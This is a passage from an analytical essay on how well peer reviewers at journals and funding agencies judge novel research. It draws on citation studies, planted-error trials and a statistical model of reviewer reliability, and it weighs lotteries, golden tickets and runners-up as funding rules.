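*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science* (2021) reports a similar outcome at a Swiss programme for breakthrough research. Scientists with a record of novel work were more likely than others to apply, but evaluators rated them lower and they won funding less often.

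### Finished results and promises

Journals judge work that has already succeeded to some degree, while funders judge plans. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) uses a mathematical model to argue that this difference alone can lead fair reviewers to favour different science for publication than for funding. In the model, scientists value results that change what they believe. Gross explains in slides on the work that an experiment's value is the expected value of its outcomes.

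Suppose a safe experiment will produce a result worth 4. A surprising hypothesis would be worth 10 if it proved right and 1 if it proved wrong. Grant reviewers give it a 10% chance, so they value the proposal at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and prefer the safe experiment. The scientist has private reasons to put the chance at 60%, which makes the same proposal worth 6.4. If the scientist finds a way to run the experiment and it works, journal reviewers will value the result at 10. The grant reviewers' doubts are what make the result interesting, so a funder can reject the proposal and a journal can welcome the result without anyone being biased.

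The records fit this account fairly well.

| Record | What reviewers had in front of them | Effect of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 49 journals | Finished papers | More acceptances |
| NIH renewals | Papers from the first grant, plus a new plan | More renewals |
| ERC | The applicant's past papers, plus a new plan | Fewer awards, after adjustment |
| Swiss programme | An application for new research | Lower ratings, fewer awards |

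The NIH renewals are an especially useful case because the novelty was in papers the grant had already funded. The ERC is a less clear case because, although its panels could also see an applicant's novel papers, those papers may have been little help in predicting whether the next project would work.

A simpler explanation for the same pattern is that scientists may never write up novel experiments that don't work, so journals receive mostly the novel projects that succeeded. Funders have to choose projects before anyone knows which will succeed.

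### Whether the studies measure the same novelty

The journal study compared fifths of all papers ranked by novelty, whereas Wang and colleagues looked at the top 1%. A harsh penalty on the most novel papers could easily go unnoticed in the average for a fifth. If journals' acceptance rate for the top 1% were 20 percentage points lower than for the rest of the most novel fifth, the average for that fifth would fall by only one point. In the medical-school competition, too, reviewers rewarded moderate novelty but marked down extreme novelty.

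Journal pairs may also miss what scientists mean by a new idea. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, tested this on 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications*, a journal that publishes many of its reviews. They used AI models to find sentences where authors promoted something as new and sentences where reviewers judged novelty. The share of a paper's introduction devoted to promoting novelty had a correlation of only 0.05 with the paper's journal-pair score, so the two measures were almost unrelated. The amount of promotion is, however, a crude guide to how new a paper is.

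Authors and reviewers also stressed different things. In 87% of papers the authors promoted a new result, while 38% promoted new theory and 30% a new method. Reviewers spread their attention more evenly, and only half of their comments on a specific kind of novelty were about results. When authors promoted a new result, at least one reviewer praised the novelty of the results in 49% of cases. Reviewers disputed such a claim in under 1% of papers. In most of the remaining cases they presumably didn't comment on it. The journal had accepted all of these papers, so disputes over novelty were probably much more common among those it rejected.

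Promotional wording seemed to matter most when a paper's novelty was uncertain. Among moderately novel papers, reviewers disagreed more about how new the work was when the wording was more promotional. Yang and Zhang suggest that reviewers rely more on the authors' framing when the evidence is ambiguous.

Reviewers may also judge a paper's novelty by the age of its references. *What Drives Paper Acceptance* (2025) reports that reviewers gave lower novelty scores to papers that cited mostly older work. Reviewers could therefore see a paper that revives a forgotten idea from another field as dated, even if the combination of journals it cites marks it as novel.

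### Whether editors correct reviewers

The journal records only partly support the idea that journals treat novel work better because editors can overrule timid reviewers. Reviewers at these journals did not mark novel papers down overall, so editors had no visible penalty to correct. At *Cell*, editors seem to have added their own preference for novel work. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that these editors may want to set the journal apart from competitors, or may have unusual time and expertise for judging complex ideas.

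At the NIH, by contrast, institutes mostly fund applications in order of their scores. *Choose Your Moments*, a survey experiment, found that biomedical researchers would rather fund projects that divide reviewers than rely on the average score alone. Favoring such projects would help novel work only if it divides reviewers more than other work does, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found no sign of that at journals. ERC panels had full control over whom to fund, and that was not enough to help novel work either.

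### Work that authors never submit

Scientists may also hold back their strangest ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies did not constrain them. Some said they would pursue more ambitious programmes or test hypotheses that others think unlikely to succeed. They had chosen to apply to an unconventional funder, so they may have been more frustrated with funding agencies than most scientists.

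Scientists who publish novel work do not seem to avoid applying for grants. They were more likely than others to apply to the Swiss programme, and 1.01% of ERC applicants' earlier papers were in the top 1% for novelty, almost exactly the world average. But these scientists may still have submitted cautious proposals, and neither study could check for that.

Rejection may make scientists more cautious. Early-career applicants who reached the ERC's second stage but did not win a grant later published less highly novel work. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these applicants learned that novelty is not rewarded. Some may instead have lacked the money to continue.

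Self-censorship by authors can make reviewers look fairer to novel work than they are. If authors submit a novel paper only when the evidence for it is overwhelming, the novel papers that journals receive will be stronger than average. Reviewers could then accept them at the usual rate while holding them to a higher standard.

### Why the records cannot settle the question

To detect a novelty penalty, researchers need to compare novel and conventional work of equal merit, but these records contain no independent measure of merit. Teplitskiy and colleagues use reviewers' recommendations as one substitute, but the reviewers are the people whose fairness is in question. The other substitute is citations, and the findings on those conflict. In the journal study, novel papers had more citations after one year and fewer after five, although the five-year sample was smaller and the result changed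 with the adjustments. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers were behind at first and ahead later.

Besides the stage of review, the journal and funding studies differ in their fields, their definitions of novelty and the people who chose to submit. None of them followed the same ideas from proposal to manuscript, so we can't tell how far results persuade reviewers and how far weak novel projects are dropped before they reach a journal.

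## Whether reviewers' scores match what happens later

The records of journals and funders show only what reviewers chose. Testing whether they chose well requires a standard independent of the reviewers. Most researchers have used the citations that a paper or grant later received. Others have planted errors in a manuscript and counted how many the reviewers found. Both standards have serious defects, but they test whether reviewers are right rather than whether they agree with each other.

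### Conference scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other papers had cited its submissions. They compared each paper's average score with the logarithm of its citation count, so that a few heavily cited papers wouldn't dominate the result. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

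Cortes and Lawrence also found later versions of 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. For these papers the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but clearly above zero. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not strong ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Part of the difference between the two correlations would arise even if reviewers judged strong and weak papers equally well. The accepted papers were roughly the top quarter by score, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation just as it lowers reliability. If scores and citations correlated at 0.30 across all submissions, both followed bell curves, and the conference accepted the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers, 0.05, is about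 two standard errors below 0.15. Reviewers may well be worse at ranking strong papers, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

Reviewers scored papers for overall quality and weren't trying to predict citations. The review form had a separate question about impact, and their answers to it correlated with accepted papers' citations at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, which wasn't designed as a forecast, correlated more strongly, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written, since a clear paper is easier to review and to build on. Alternatively, reviewers may feel confident about papers on popular topics, which also attract more citations. If so, low confidence would be a poor reason to discount an unfamiliar idea.

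### What happened to manuscripts that journals rejected

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, editors rejected 722 of them without sending them to reviewers, and the journals accepted 62. Other journals published 757 of the 946 rejected manuscripts. On average, the accepted articles earned more citations than the rejected ones, and manuscripts rejected after review earned more than those rejected without review.

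The journals did much worse with the most influential work. They rejected all of the 14 most cited articles, 12 of them without review, so reviewers deserve little of the blame. The journals accepted only about one in 13 of the articles that eventually reached print, and a lottery with the same odds would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. So the journals seem to have picked out the few most cited articles about as well as a lottery would. Their judgment may have been worse than this comparison suggests, because publication in *The Lancet* brings an article more readers, which may lead to more citations.

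Clancy's survey of this research, *What does peer review know?*, reports that reviewers' scores had a weak positive correlation with later citations among 89 manuscripts that the three journals rejected after review. Among the 40 accepted manuscripts with scores, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Based on the study, the European Association of Science Editors warns in *Peer review effectiveness* (2016) that methods that raise the average quality of published work may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. That would happen if outstanding papers often have visible faults too. But we can't tell from citation counts alone whether the 14 articles were unconventional.

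In *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (2011), Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues followed a year of submissions to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, a less selective journal. They counted each article's citations in the three years after publication and compared the count with the group average.

| | Cited more than average | Cited less than average, or never published |
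|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 73 | 55 |
| Rejected or withdrawn | 92 | 287 |

Jackson and colleagues count 71% of these outcomes as correct and conclude that peer review largely succeeds, but a journal that rejected every submission would have scored 67%. It is fairer to compare the accepted articles, 57% of which were cited more than average, with the others, 24% of which were. The editors therefore had some ability to pick articles that would be cited more, unless the journal's own readership caused the difference.

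The reviewers' ratings predicted citations less well than the editors' decisions did. Given one highly cited article and one little-cited article chosen at random, the ratings would put them in the right order only about 59% of the time. Ratings of originality strongly affected whether the journal accepted an article but had no clear link with its citations. Ratings of how clearly an article was written were linked to its citations, which fits Cortes and Lawrence's suspicion about clarity.

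### Whether acceptance creates the citations

A journal's prestige can bring its papers more readers and citations, which can make its decisions look right. Comparing papers within the same journal is one way around this problem, because they share its prestige. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that papers rejected elsewhere earned, on average, 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally published them.

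Economists usually circulate drafts long before publication, so others can cite a paper even if a journal rejects it. Clancy describes a study by Card and DellaVigna of about 30,000 submissions to four top economics journals. Papers with better reviews later received more citations, even among those the journals rejected.

Clancy also describes a study of 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s, which found no significant link between reviews and citations. None of the reviewers discussed whether other researchers would cite the paper, and only about 6% of their negative comments concerned the choice of topic. Most dealt with general impressions, the soundness of the argument or specific faults. The study covered only 167 papers, all of them accepted, so it could easily have missed a weak link.

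### Harsh reviews and highly cited papers

*Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,000 papers from *Nature Communications*, 1,000 from each year between 2017 and 2024. An AI model split the reviews into separate comments, matched each one with the authors' reply, and rated how severe the criticism was, how intellectually useful it was and how much work the authors did in response. Papers that faced stronger criticism, better comments and heavier revision earned more citations in their first three years, which seems to contradict the usual expectation that heavily criticized papers will have less impact. The gap was largest when the strong criticism concerned a paper's novelty or its central concepts.

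Selection could produce this pattern even if harsh reviews are usually a bad sign. Suppose a journal accepts a paper when its strengths outweigh its reviewers' objections. A paper that meets severe objections then needs greater strengths to get in than one that meets mild objections. Harshly reviewed papers would therefore tend to be stronger among those accepted, although they might be weaker among all submissions. Jiang and colleagues had no rejected papers to compare, and they don't claim that harsh reviews cause citations. Heavy revision may also have improved the papers.

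The same kind of selection may help explain why scores did not predict citations among papers accepted at NeurIPS. If area chairs accept a low-scoring paper only when they see something special in it, the accepted papers with low scores will be unusually good for their scores.

### Two readings of the same NIH grants

For grants, the main evidence is a study by Li and Agha (2015), which Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints with notes. They followed 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each had a percentile score, which ranks an application against others that the same panel reviewed, with 0 being the best. Li and Agha left out unfunded applications because funding itself helps scientists publish, so a difference between funded and unfunded applicants could reflect the money as well as the panel's foresight.

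Grants that scored about 10 points worse, a typical difference within the sample, led to 19% fewer citations. Panels could have produced this gap by rewarding famous applicants, so Li and Agha compared grants from the same panel and year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers and citations, previous grants, career stage and institution. The gap was still 15%. Worse-scoring grants also led to 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer related patents. The panels had therefore found something in the applications that was not in the applicants' CVs.

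Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed the same data and reached a much more negative conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. Only grants with scores of 2 or better stood out from the rest. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations at all.

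These results conflict less than they seem to, because Li and Agha estimated average differences while Fang and colleagues asked how well scores predict the result of an individual grant. Fang and colleagues estimated that a score one percentile point better goes with 9.6 more citations, so a 10-point advantage goes with about 96. That is large compared with the full sample's average of 291 citations per grant, but individual grants typically differed from that average by 574. This variation obscures the advantage when comparing any two grants, but it averages out over thousands of grants, so the difference in average citations remains.

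The two teams also handled citations differently. Fang and colleagues used raw counts, which let a few very highly cited grants dominate, while Li and Agha modelled percentage differences. Clancy thinks this is probably the main reason for the disagreement and prefers Li and Agha's approach for such lopsided data. Fang and colleagues also kept only the grants with the best scores, which narrowed the range of scores, much as acceptance did at NeurIPS. They did not adjust for the year of the award, however, and warn that this could make scores look more predictive than they are, because citations became more common over time as the NIH became more selective. Li and Agha did adjust for the year and still found the 15% gap.

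Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and then choose among them by lottery. Their results support a lottery between applications at, say, the 8th and 12th percentiles, where the score is almost no help. They give less support to a lottery across the whole top 20%, because it would ignore the advantage of applications with the very best scores. According to Clancy, a top-scoring grant was about twice as likely as one at the 10th percentile to produce a paper among the most cited 0.1%.

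Neither analysis shows how rejected applications would have done, but the 2009 economic stimulus let the NIH fund some projects it would normally have rejected. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim compared these with normally funded projects. A normal project had a 7% chance of producing one of the most cited 5% of papers in the study, and a stimulus project had a 4% chance. Both groups had funding, so funding alone doesn't explain why the projects reviewers preferred did better. The gap is also small enough to show that a funder turns away many good projects.

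### What citations miss in novel work

Cortes and Lawrence point out that citations leave out a paper's use in industry or public policy. Citations are also noisy, so even a score that tracked a paper's worth perfectly would correlate imperfectly with them. Reviewers may therefore be somewhat better judges than these studies suggest.

For novel work, citations could instead make reviewers look more accurate than they are, because reviewers and citing authors often belong to the same community. If a field misreads a new idea, reviewers will give it low scores and colleagues will ignore it, so the low scores will look accurate. The underrated Paper D in the invented example could be counted as a correct rejection. Highly novel papers are also slow to attract citations, as Wang and colleagues found, so the three-year counts at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* and *Nature Communications*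 would miss much of their influence. Cortes and Lawrence allowed seven years, which is better but may still be too short.

None of the comparisons between scores and citations separated novel work from other research. They estimate how well scores match citations for research in general, and we can't assume that the estimate holds for unfamiliar ideas.

### Manuscripts with planted errors

Planting errors in a paper avoids the problems of citations, because the researchers know in advance what the errors are. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a detectable difference. Reviewers who did not know they were in a study, combined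 with similar reviewers who did know, mentioned an average of 1.9 weaknesses.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the largest trial, tested whether training helps reviewers at the *BMJ*. It recruited 609 reviewers and planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published medical papers. All the reviewers assessed the first paper. Then one group attended a full day of training, another received a package to study at home, and the rest received no training. The reviewers assessed the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

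| Group | Major errors found in second paper (of 9) | Major errors found in third paper (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Training day | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 |

At first, trained reviewers found up to one more error than untrained reviewers. By the third paper, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for reviewers' starting ability. About 80% of the people in each training group had expected their reviews to improve. The averages may overstate how many errors a typical reviewer finds, because people who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

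Later research hasn't found a much better form of training. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, concludes that training may have little or no effect on review quality. It estimates that reviewers find 3.25 out of nine errors with training and 2.7 without, but this estimate comes from a single trial, apparently the one at the *BMJ*.

Reviewers missed some kinds of errors more often than others. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) found that reviewers most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors in how a study was placed in context.

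Several reviewers together will catch more errors than one. On the first paper, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors on average, or 29%. If the three reviewers on a normal committee worked independently and every error were equally easy to spot, together they would find about 64%, or nearly six, and miss just over three. In practice they would miss more, because some errors are harder to spot and all three would tend to miss the same ones.

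Planted errors may differ from the mistakes scientists make. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that their manuscripts were worse than those the *BMJ* normally sends out for review. The reviewers also knew they were in a study, and some found the original papers online. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to recommend rejection, in which case they could have found more than the count shows. An author's own mistake may be harder to see than a planted one, because it fits the rest of the argument.

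Reviewers also miss many problems in real papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. A reporting deficiency, such as leaving out how patients were assigned, is not necessarily a mistake in the research, but a reviewer could find it with a checklist.

A paper's conclusion also affects how many errors reviewers find in it. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference between treatments and rated the identical methods higher in the version with a positive result, which is bias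 rather than noise. The experiment did not test surprising results, but if they attract extra scrutiny in the same way, reviewers will find more faults in novel work even when it is just as sound.

### Published papers, submitted again

The best-known test of journal review checked whether journals would accept papers they had already published. In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) chose one article from each of 12 leading psychology journals, all by researchers from prestigious American departments. They replaced the names and affiliations with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier.

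Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers realised that the journal had already published the article. The remaining nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 reviewers recommended against publication, often citing "serious methodological flaws". Critics of journals still often cite the experiment. Lorig (2026), in *Publishing Without Journals*, calls it the classic demonstration that review is inaccurate.

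Nine papers are far too few for that conclusion. These journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, so a lottery with that rejection rate would reject at least eight of nine papers 44% of the time. But the result suggests less consistency than at NeurIPS, where one committee accepted about half of the papers that another had accepted. At that rate, the journals would accept at most one of nine papers 2% of the time.

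Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of articles resubmitted with prestigious names, so they couldn't separate prejudice against unknown institutions from ordinary noise. A result that was new when the journal first published it may also have seemed less interesting two years later, even to a reviewer who didn't recognise the paper. The reviewers could also have been right about the flaws, in which case the journals should not have accepted the articles in the first place.

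Critics also objected to the experiment's deception on ethical grounds, because editors and reviewers had not agreed to take part and spent time on manuscripts that Peters and Ceci did not intend to publish. Others sided with Peters and Ceci. Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, responded with a satirical "author's formula" for getting published, which advises authors not to challenge existing beliefs or obtain surprising results. Peters and Ceci's experiment can't support that advice, because the journals had already accepted these papers and nothing suggests that they were unusually novel.

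### Screening, ranking and checking

Reviewers do best at screening out weak work. In medicine, economics and biomedical grants, research that scored well or was accepted tended to be cited more, and the committees at NeurIPS also agreed most about weak papers. But scores and decisions were far from perfect predictors of citations. The *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, for example, did not publish 92 articles that were later well cited.

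Ranking strong work is harder, but the evidence does not show that reviewers are useless at it. Li and Agha found that NIH scores were most informative among the top-scored applications, whereas Cortes and Lawrence concluded the opposite about conference papers. NIH panels may be able to recognise a few exceptional applications without being able to rank the merely good ones. But two NeurIPS committees rarely chose the same papers for special honours, so we shouldn't assume that every kind of expert panel can recognise exceptional work.

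Finding mistakes is the weakest of the three skills. One serious flaw is enough to justify rejecting a paper, but a reviewer would have to find every serious flaw to certify that a paper is sound. In the *BMJ* trial, untrained reviewers found an average of only about two of the second paper's nine major errors, yet 76% recommended rejecting it. Acceptance by reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a paper is free of errors. Even the rejections may not show that reviewers can recognize a flawed paper, because the trial didn't test whether they would also have rejected a version without the errors.

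## An estimate of how often experts get it right

No study seems to have measured how often experts rank highly novel research correctly. We can estimate it by combining the agreement between committees with a simple model of how reviewers score papers. Some of the model's assumptions rest on data and others are guesses, and the estimate depends most on the guesses.

### A model of reviewers' scores

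Suppose every paper has a consensus quality, and each reviewer's score is this quality plus noise. Quality and noise both follow bell curves, and each reviewer's noise is independent of the others'. To keep the arithmetic simple, let consensus quality have a standard deviation of one point, so about two-thirds of papers lie within a point of the average.

In this model, two committees' average scores for the same papers correlate only because both reflect consensus quality. If the averages correlate at r, each committee's averages correlate with consensus quality itself at √r. This is higher than r because consensus quality contains no noise. For two papers picked at random, the chance that a committee puts them in the same order as the consensus would is

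probability of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. If r is 0, the committee is guessing and the chance is 50%. If r is 1, the chance is 100%. The NeurIPS committees' first scores in 2021 correlated at 0.575, which gives about 77%.

The 77% figure averages over easy and hard pairs. When two papers differ by two points in consensus quality, the committee orders them correctly 95% of the time. This falls to 79% when they differ by one point and 58% when they differ by a quarter of a point. A conference choosing among similar papers will therefore do much worse than 77%.

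The bell curves are an assumption, but they fit NeurIPS well. Arbuzov and colleagues used the same kind of model and set its noise so that committees' scores would correlate at 0.55, as they did in 2014. The model predicted that a second committee would accept 50.5% of the papers the first had accepted. The real overlaps, which the researchers had not used to set the noise, were 50% in 2014 and 49% in 2021. But as Arbuzov and colleagues point out, the model treats any taste that all reviewers share as quality, even if that taste is bad.

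### From a committee to a single reviewer

Averaging more reviewers' scores reduces noise, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much reliability rises as a result:

reliability of n reviewers = n × ρ / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the reliability of one reviewer. We can also run it backwards. If four reviewers together have a reliability of 0.575, each one alone has a reliability of about 0.25. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, and the ranking formula then gives exactly two-thirds. One reviewer, shown two random papers, picks the better one two times in three.

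Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 12 such reviewers, who together would order 85% of pairs correctly. The first few reviewers help most. Going from one reviewer to four raises the success rate by ten percentage points, and adding another eight reviewers raises it by only eight more points.

The model assumes four reviewers per committee, but Beygelzimer and colleagues report only that 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews when authors first saw them. If committees had three reviewers, each reviewer would have a reliability of 0.31 and order 69% of pairs correctly, and nine reviewers together would reach a reliability of 0.8. Grant reviewers are about as reliable or slightly less so. For the four Norwegian funders, Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that a reliability of 0.75 would take between 8 and 14 reviewers per application. With four reviewers per committee, the model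 gives nine for the same reliability.

Some recommendations are much lower. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes an NIH simulation in which the ideal number of reviewers was four, and notes that even four would be hard to adopt across the agency. The right number depends on how fine a distinction the funder wants to make. *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* applies the standard formula from survey sampling, in which halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. If reviewers' scores for a proposal typically differ from their average by one point, four reviewers can estimate that average to within about one point, and 16 to within about half a point. Estimating it to within a tenth of a point would take 385.

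Using more reviewers also takes a lot of time. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that eight full reviews per paper would take 16 expert hours instead of the current six. In their simulation, eight reviews raise the chance of acceptance for a paper in the top 3–10% from 74% to 90%.

### If reviewers are noisier about unfamiliar work

Suppose a single reviewer's reliability falls from 0.25 to 0.10 when the work is unlike anything the reviewer knows. The 0.10 is an assumption, not a measurement.

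| | Ordinary work (reliability 0.25) | Unfamiliar work (assumed reliability 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Right order, one reviewer | 67% | 60% |
| Right order, four reviewers | 77% | 69% |
| Right order, twelve reviewers | 85% | 77% |
| Reviewers needed for a reliability of 0.8 | 12 | 36 |

On this assumption, a funder would need three times as many reviewers to judge unfamiliar work as well as ordinary work.

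A little evidence supports a number as low as 0.10. At NeurIPS in 2014, the two committees' answers about whether a paper was unusual and potentially influential correlated at only 0.27. With three reviewers per committee, that implies a reliability of 0.11 for each reviewer. But this measures agreement about which papers are unusual, not about how good they are.

A reliability of 0.10 is probably pessimistic for novel proposals, at least biomedical ones. In the medical-school competition, scores for the most novel proposals were at most about 12% more scattered than scores for the rest, which would lower reliability only from 0.25 to about 0.21. A fall to 0.10 would require 73% more scatter, unless novel proposals also differ less from each other in quality.

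### Adding a novelty penalty

So far the model has compared papers of the same kind and treated the consensus as the right answer. But if reviewers penalize novelty, the consensus quality of a highly novel paper is lower than its true worth.

Suppose a novel paper is truly half a point better than a conventional one. Reviewers have a reliability of 0.10 for the novel paper and 0.25 for the conventional one. The table shows how often a committee correctly prefers the novel paper.

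| Novelty penalty | 1 reviewer | 4 reviewers | 12 reviewers | 36 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 61% | 69% | 81% | 93% |
| 0.25 points | 53% | 56% | 60% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.5 points | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point | 44% | 39% | 31% | 19% | 7% |

As a committee grows, the gap between its average scores for the two papers approaches the real difference in quality minus the penalty. If the penalty is larger than the real difference, the worse paper tends to score higher, and each extra reviewer makes the committee more likely to choose it.

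### The estimate and what moves it

The half-point difference was only an example. For a general estimate, suppose that novel and conventional papers have the same average quality and the same spread in quality, and that we pick one of each at random. The next table shows how often a committee of four prefers the novel paper when it is the better one.

| Novelty penalty | Reliability for novel work stays at 0.25 | Reliability for novel work falls to 0.10 |
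|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 72% |
| 0.5 points | 65% | 62% |
| 1 point | 52% | 52% |

Under these assumptions, four experts recognise a better novel paper between 52% and 77% of the time. The low end is barely better than chance, and the high end equals their accuracy on ordinary work. The evidence doesn't justify picking a number in between.

The size of the penalty affects the estimate most, accounting for up to 25 percentage points, while the fall in reliability accounts for at most five. The penalty is also what we know least about. In the medical-school competition, where proposals also differed in quality by roughly a point, estimates of the drop in score ran from 0.3 to 2.7 points depending on the statistical adjustments, so the penalty could exceed one point. With a penalty of two points and the lower reliability, the committee would recognise the better novel paper only 32% of the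 time.

A study that counted correct decisions across all papers could easily miss a large penalty on novel ones. With the lower reliability, a one-point penalty cuts a committee's success rate from 72% to 52% when the novel paper is better, but raises it from 72% to 87% when the conventional paper is better. The overall success rate falls only from 72% to 69%.

The estimate for ordinary work also assumes that the consensus is correct. If consensus quality correlated with true worth at 0.8 (a purely illustrative figure) rather than 1, a NeurIPS committee would order 71% of ordinary pairs correctly instead of 77%, and even an unlimited number of reviewers would reach only 80%.

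### Rules for choosing when scores are unreliable

Funders have tried several ways of turning scores into decisions. The model helps to separate the errors that each one could repair.

| Rule | What the funder does | Error it could repair |
|---|---|---|
| Partial lottery | Draws lots among proposals near the funding line | Arbitrary choices between near-equals, and a penalty small enough to leave a proposal near the line |
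| Runners-up | Spends extra money on the next-highest average scores | Bad luck that left a good proposal just below the line |
| Golden ticket | Lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject | A penalty that one reviewer does not share |
| Reward for disagreement | Moves up proposals that divide reviewers | A penalty on work that also divides reviewers |

### Partial lotteries

New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a partial lottery in 2013, and funders in several other countries have followed. The simplest version rejects weak applications and draws lots among the rest. The British Academy has awarded its small research grants this way since 2022, partly to reduce assessors' work and limit unconscious bias. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal. It funds proposals whose range lies entirely above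 a provisional funding line, rejects those whose range lies entirely below it, and draws lots among the rest.

If a funder knows how scores relate to quality, some fixed rule will choose research that is at least as good, on average, as what a lottery would choose. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove this in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. A lottery's expected result is an average of the results of the choices it might make, and an average can't be higher than the best of those results.

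Near the funding line, though, a lottery sacrifices very little quality. In the model, when two proposals with four reviewers each have average scores a quarter of a point apart, the higher-scoring one is truly better only 56% of the time. Choosing between them by coin toss instead of by score lowers expected quality by 0.07 points and spares the panel the time spent arguing over them.

Goldberg and colleagues justify lotteries differently, for funders who don't trust any model of their reviewers. Such a funder can say only that each proposal's quality lies within some range. If two ranges overlap, either proposal could be better, and drawing lots protects the funder against the worst case. In one of their examples, reviewers are prejudiced against highly original ideas. A funder could use earlier experiments to estimate roughly how strong the prejudice is and widen the range for original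 proposals, which would bring more of them into the draw. But a funder that knew how much the prejudice lowered scores could add that amount back, which works better than a lottery in the model.

Lotteries can also let a small difference in score greatly change a proposal's chance of funding. Suppose a funder with two awards gives one to the top proposal and draws lots for the other between the next two, so each has a 50% chance. If one reviewer raises a fourth proposal's score just enough to bring it into the draw, its chance jumps from zero to a third. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing designs on reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss funder. Changing one review by one point could shift a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points. They propose making the chance rise steadily with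 the score between a floor and a ceiling. In one example, four proposals competing for two awards have chances of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

### Golden tickets and runners-up

Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer in one of its programmes guarantee funding for one proposal. A White House report has recommended such "golden tickets" for US federal agencies, and an NSF directorate is already piloting them, according to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*. Supporters argue that one enthusiastic reviewer may have noticed something that the average score doesn't reflect.

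In the model, when one reviewer scores a proposal much higher than the others do, the difference is due to chance and not to something only that reviewer saw. Scores of 9, 4, 4 and 3 therefore predict the same quality as four 5s, since both sets average 5. With four reviewers, a proposal has about a 41% chance of getting at least one score that is two or more points too high.

The model could be wrong about this, so a test on real papers is useful. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) compares rules for choosing which of 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR between 2017 and 2024 the conference should have added if it had had more room. One rule chose the papers with the highest average scores. Another imitated a golden ticket by choosing papers whose top score was far above the second-highest, after adjusting for the average. Each rule chose enough papers to increase each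 year's acceptances by 10%.

Two years later, the runners-up ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than the papers with a lone supporter (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The lone-supporter papers were cited about as much as rejected papers drawn at random. Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers. The two papers in each pair had the same average score, but only one had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. Citations were almost identical for the papers with such a reviewer and those without.

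These results fit the model, but citations are a weaker test of highly novel work because such work is slow to be cited. Wang looked at average citations, while golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs. Citation records were also missing for about 30% of the rejected papers.

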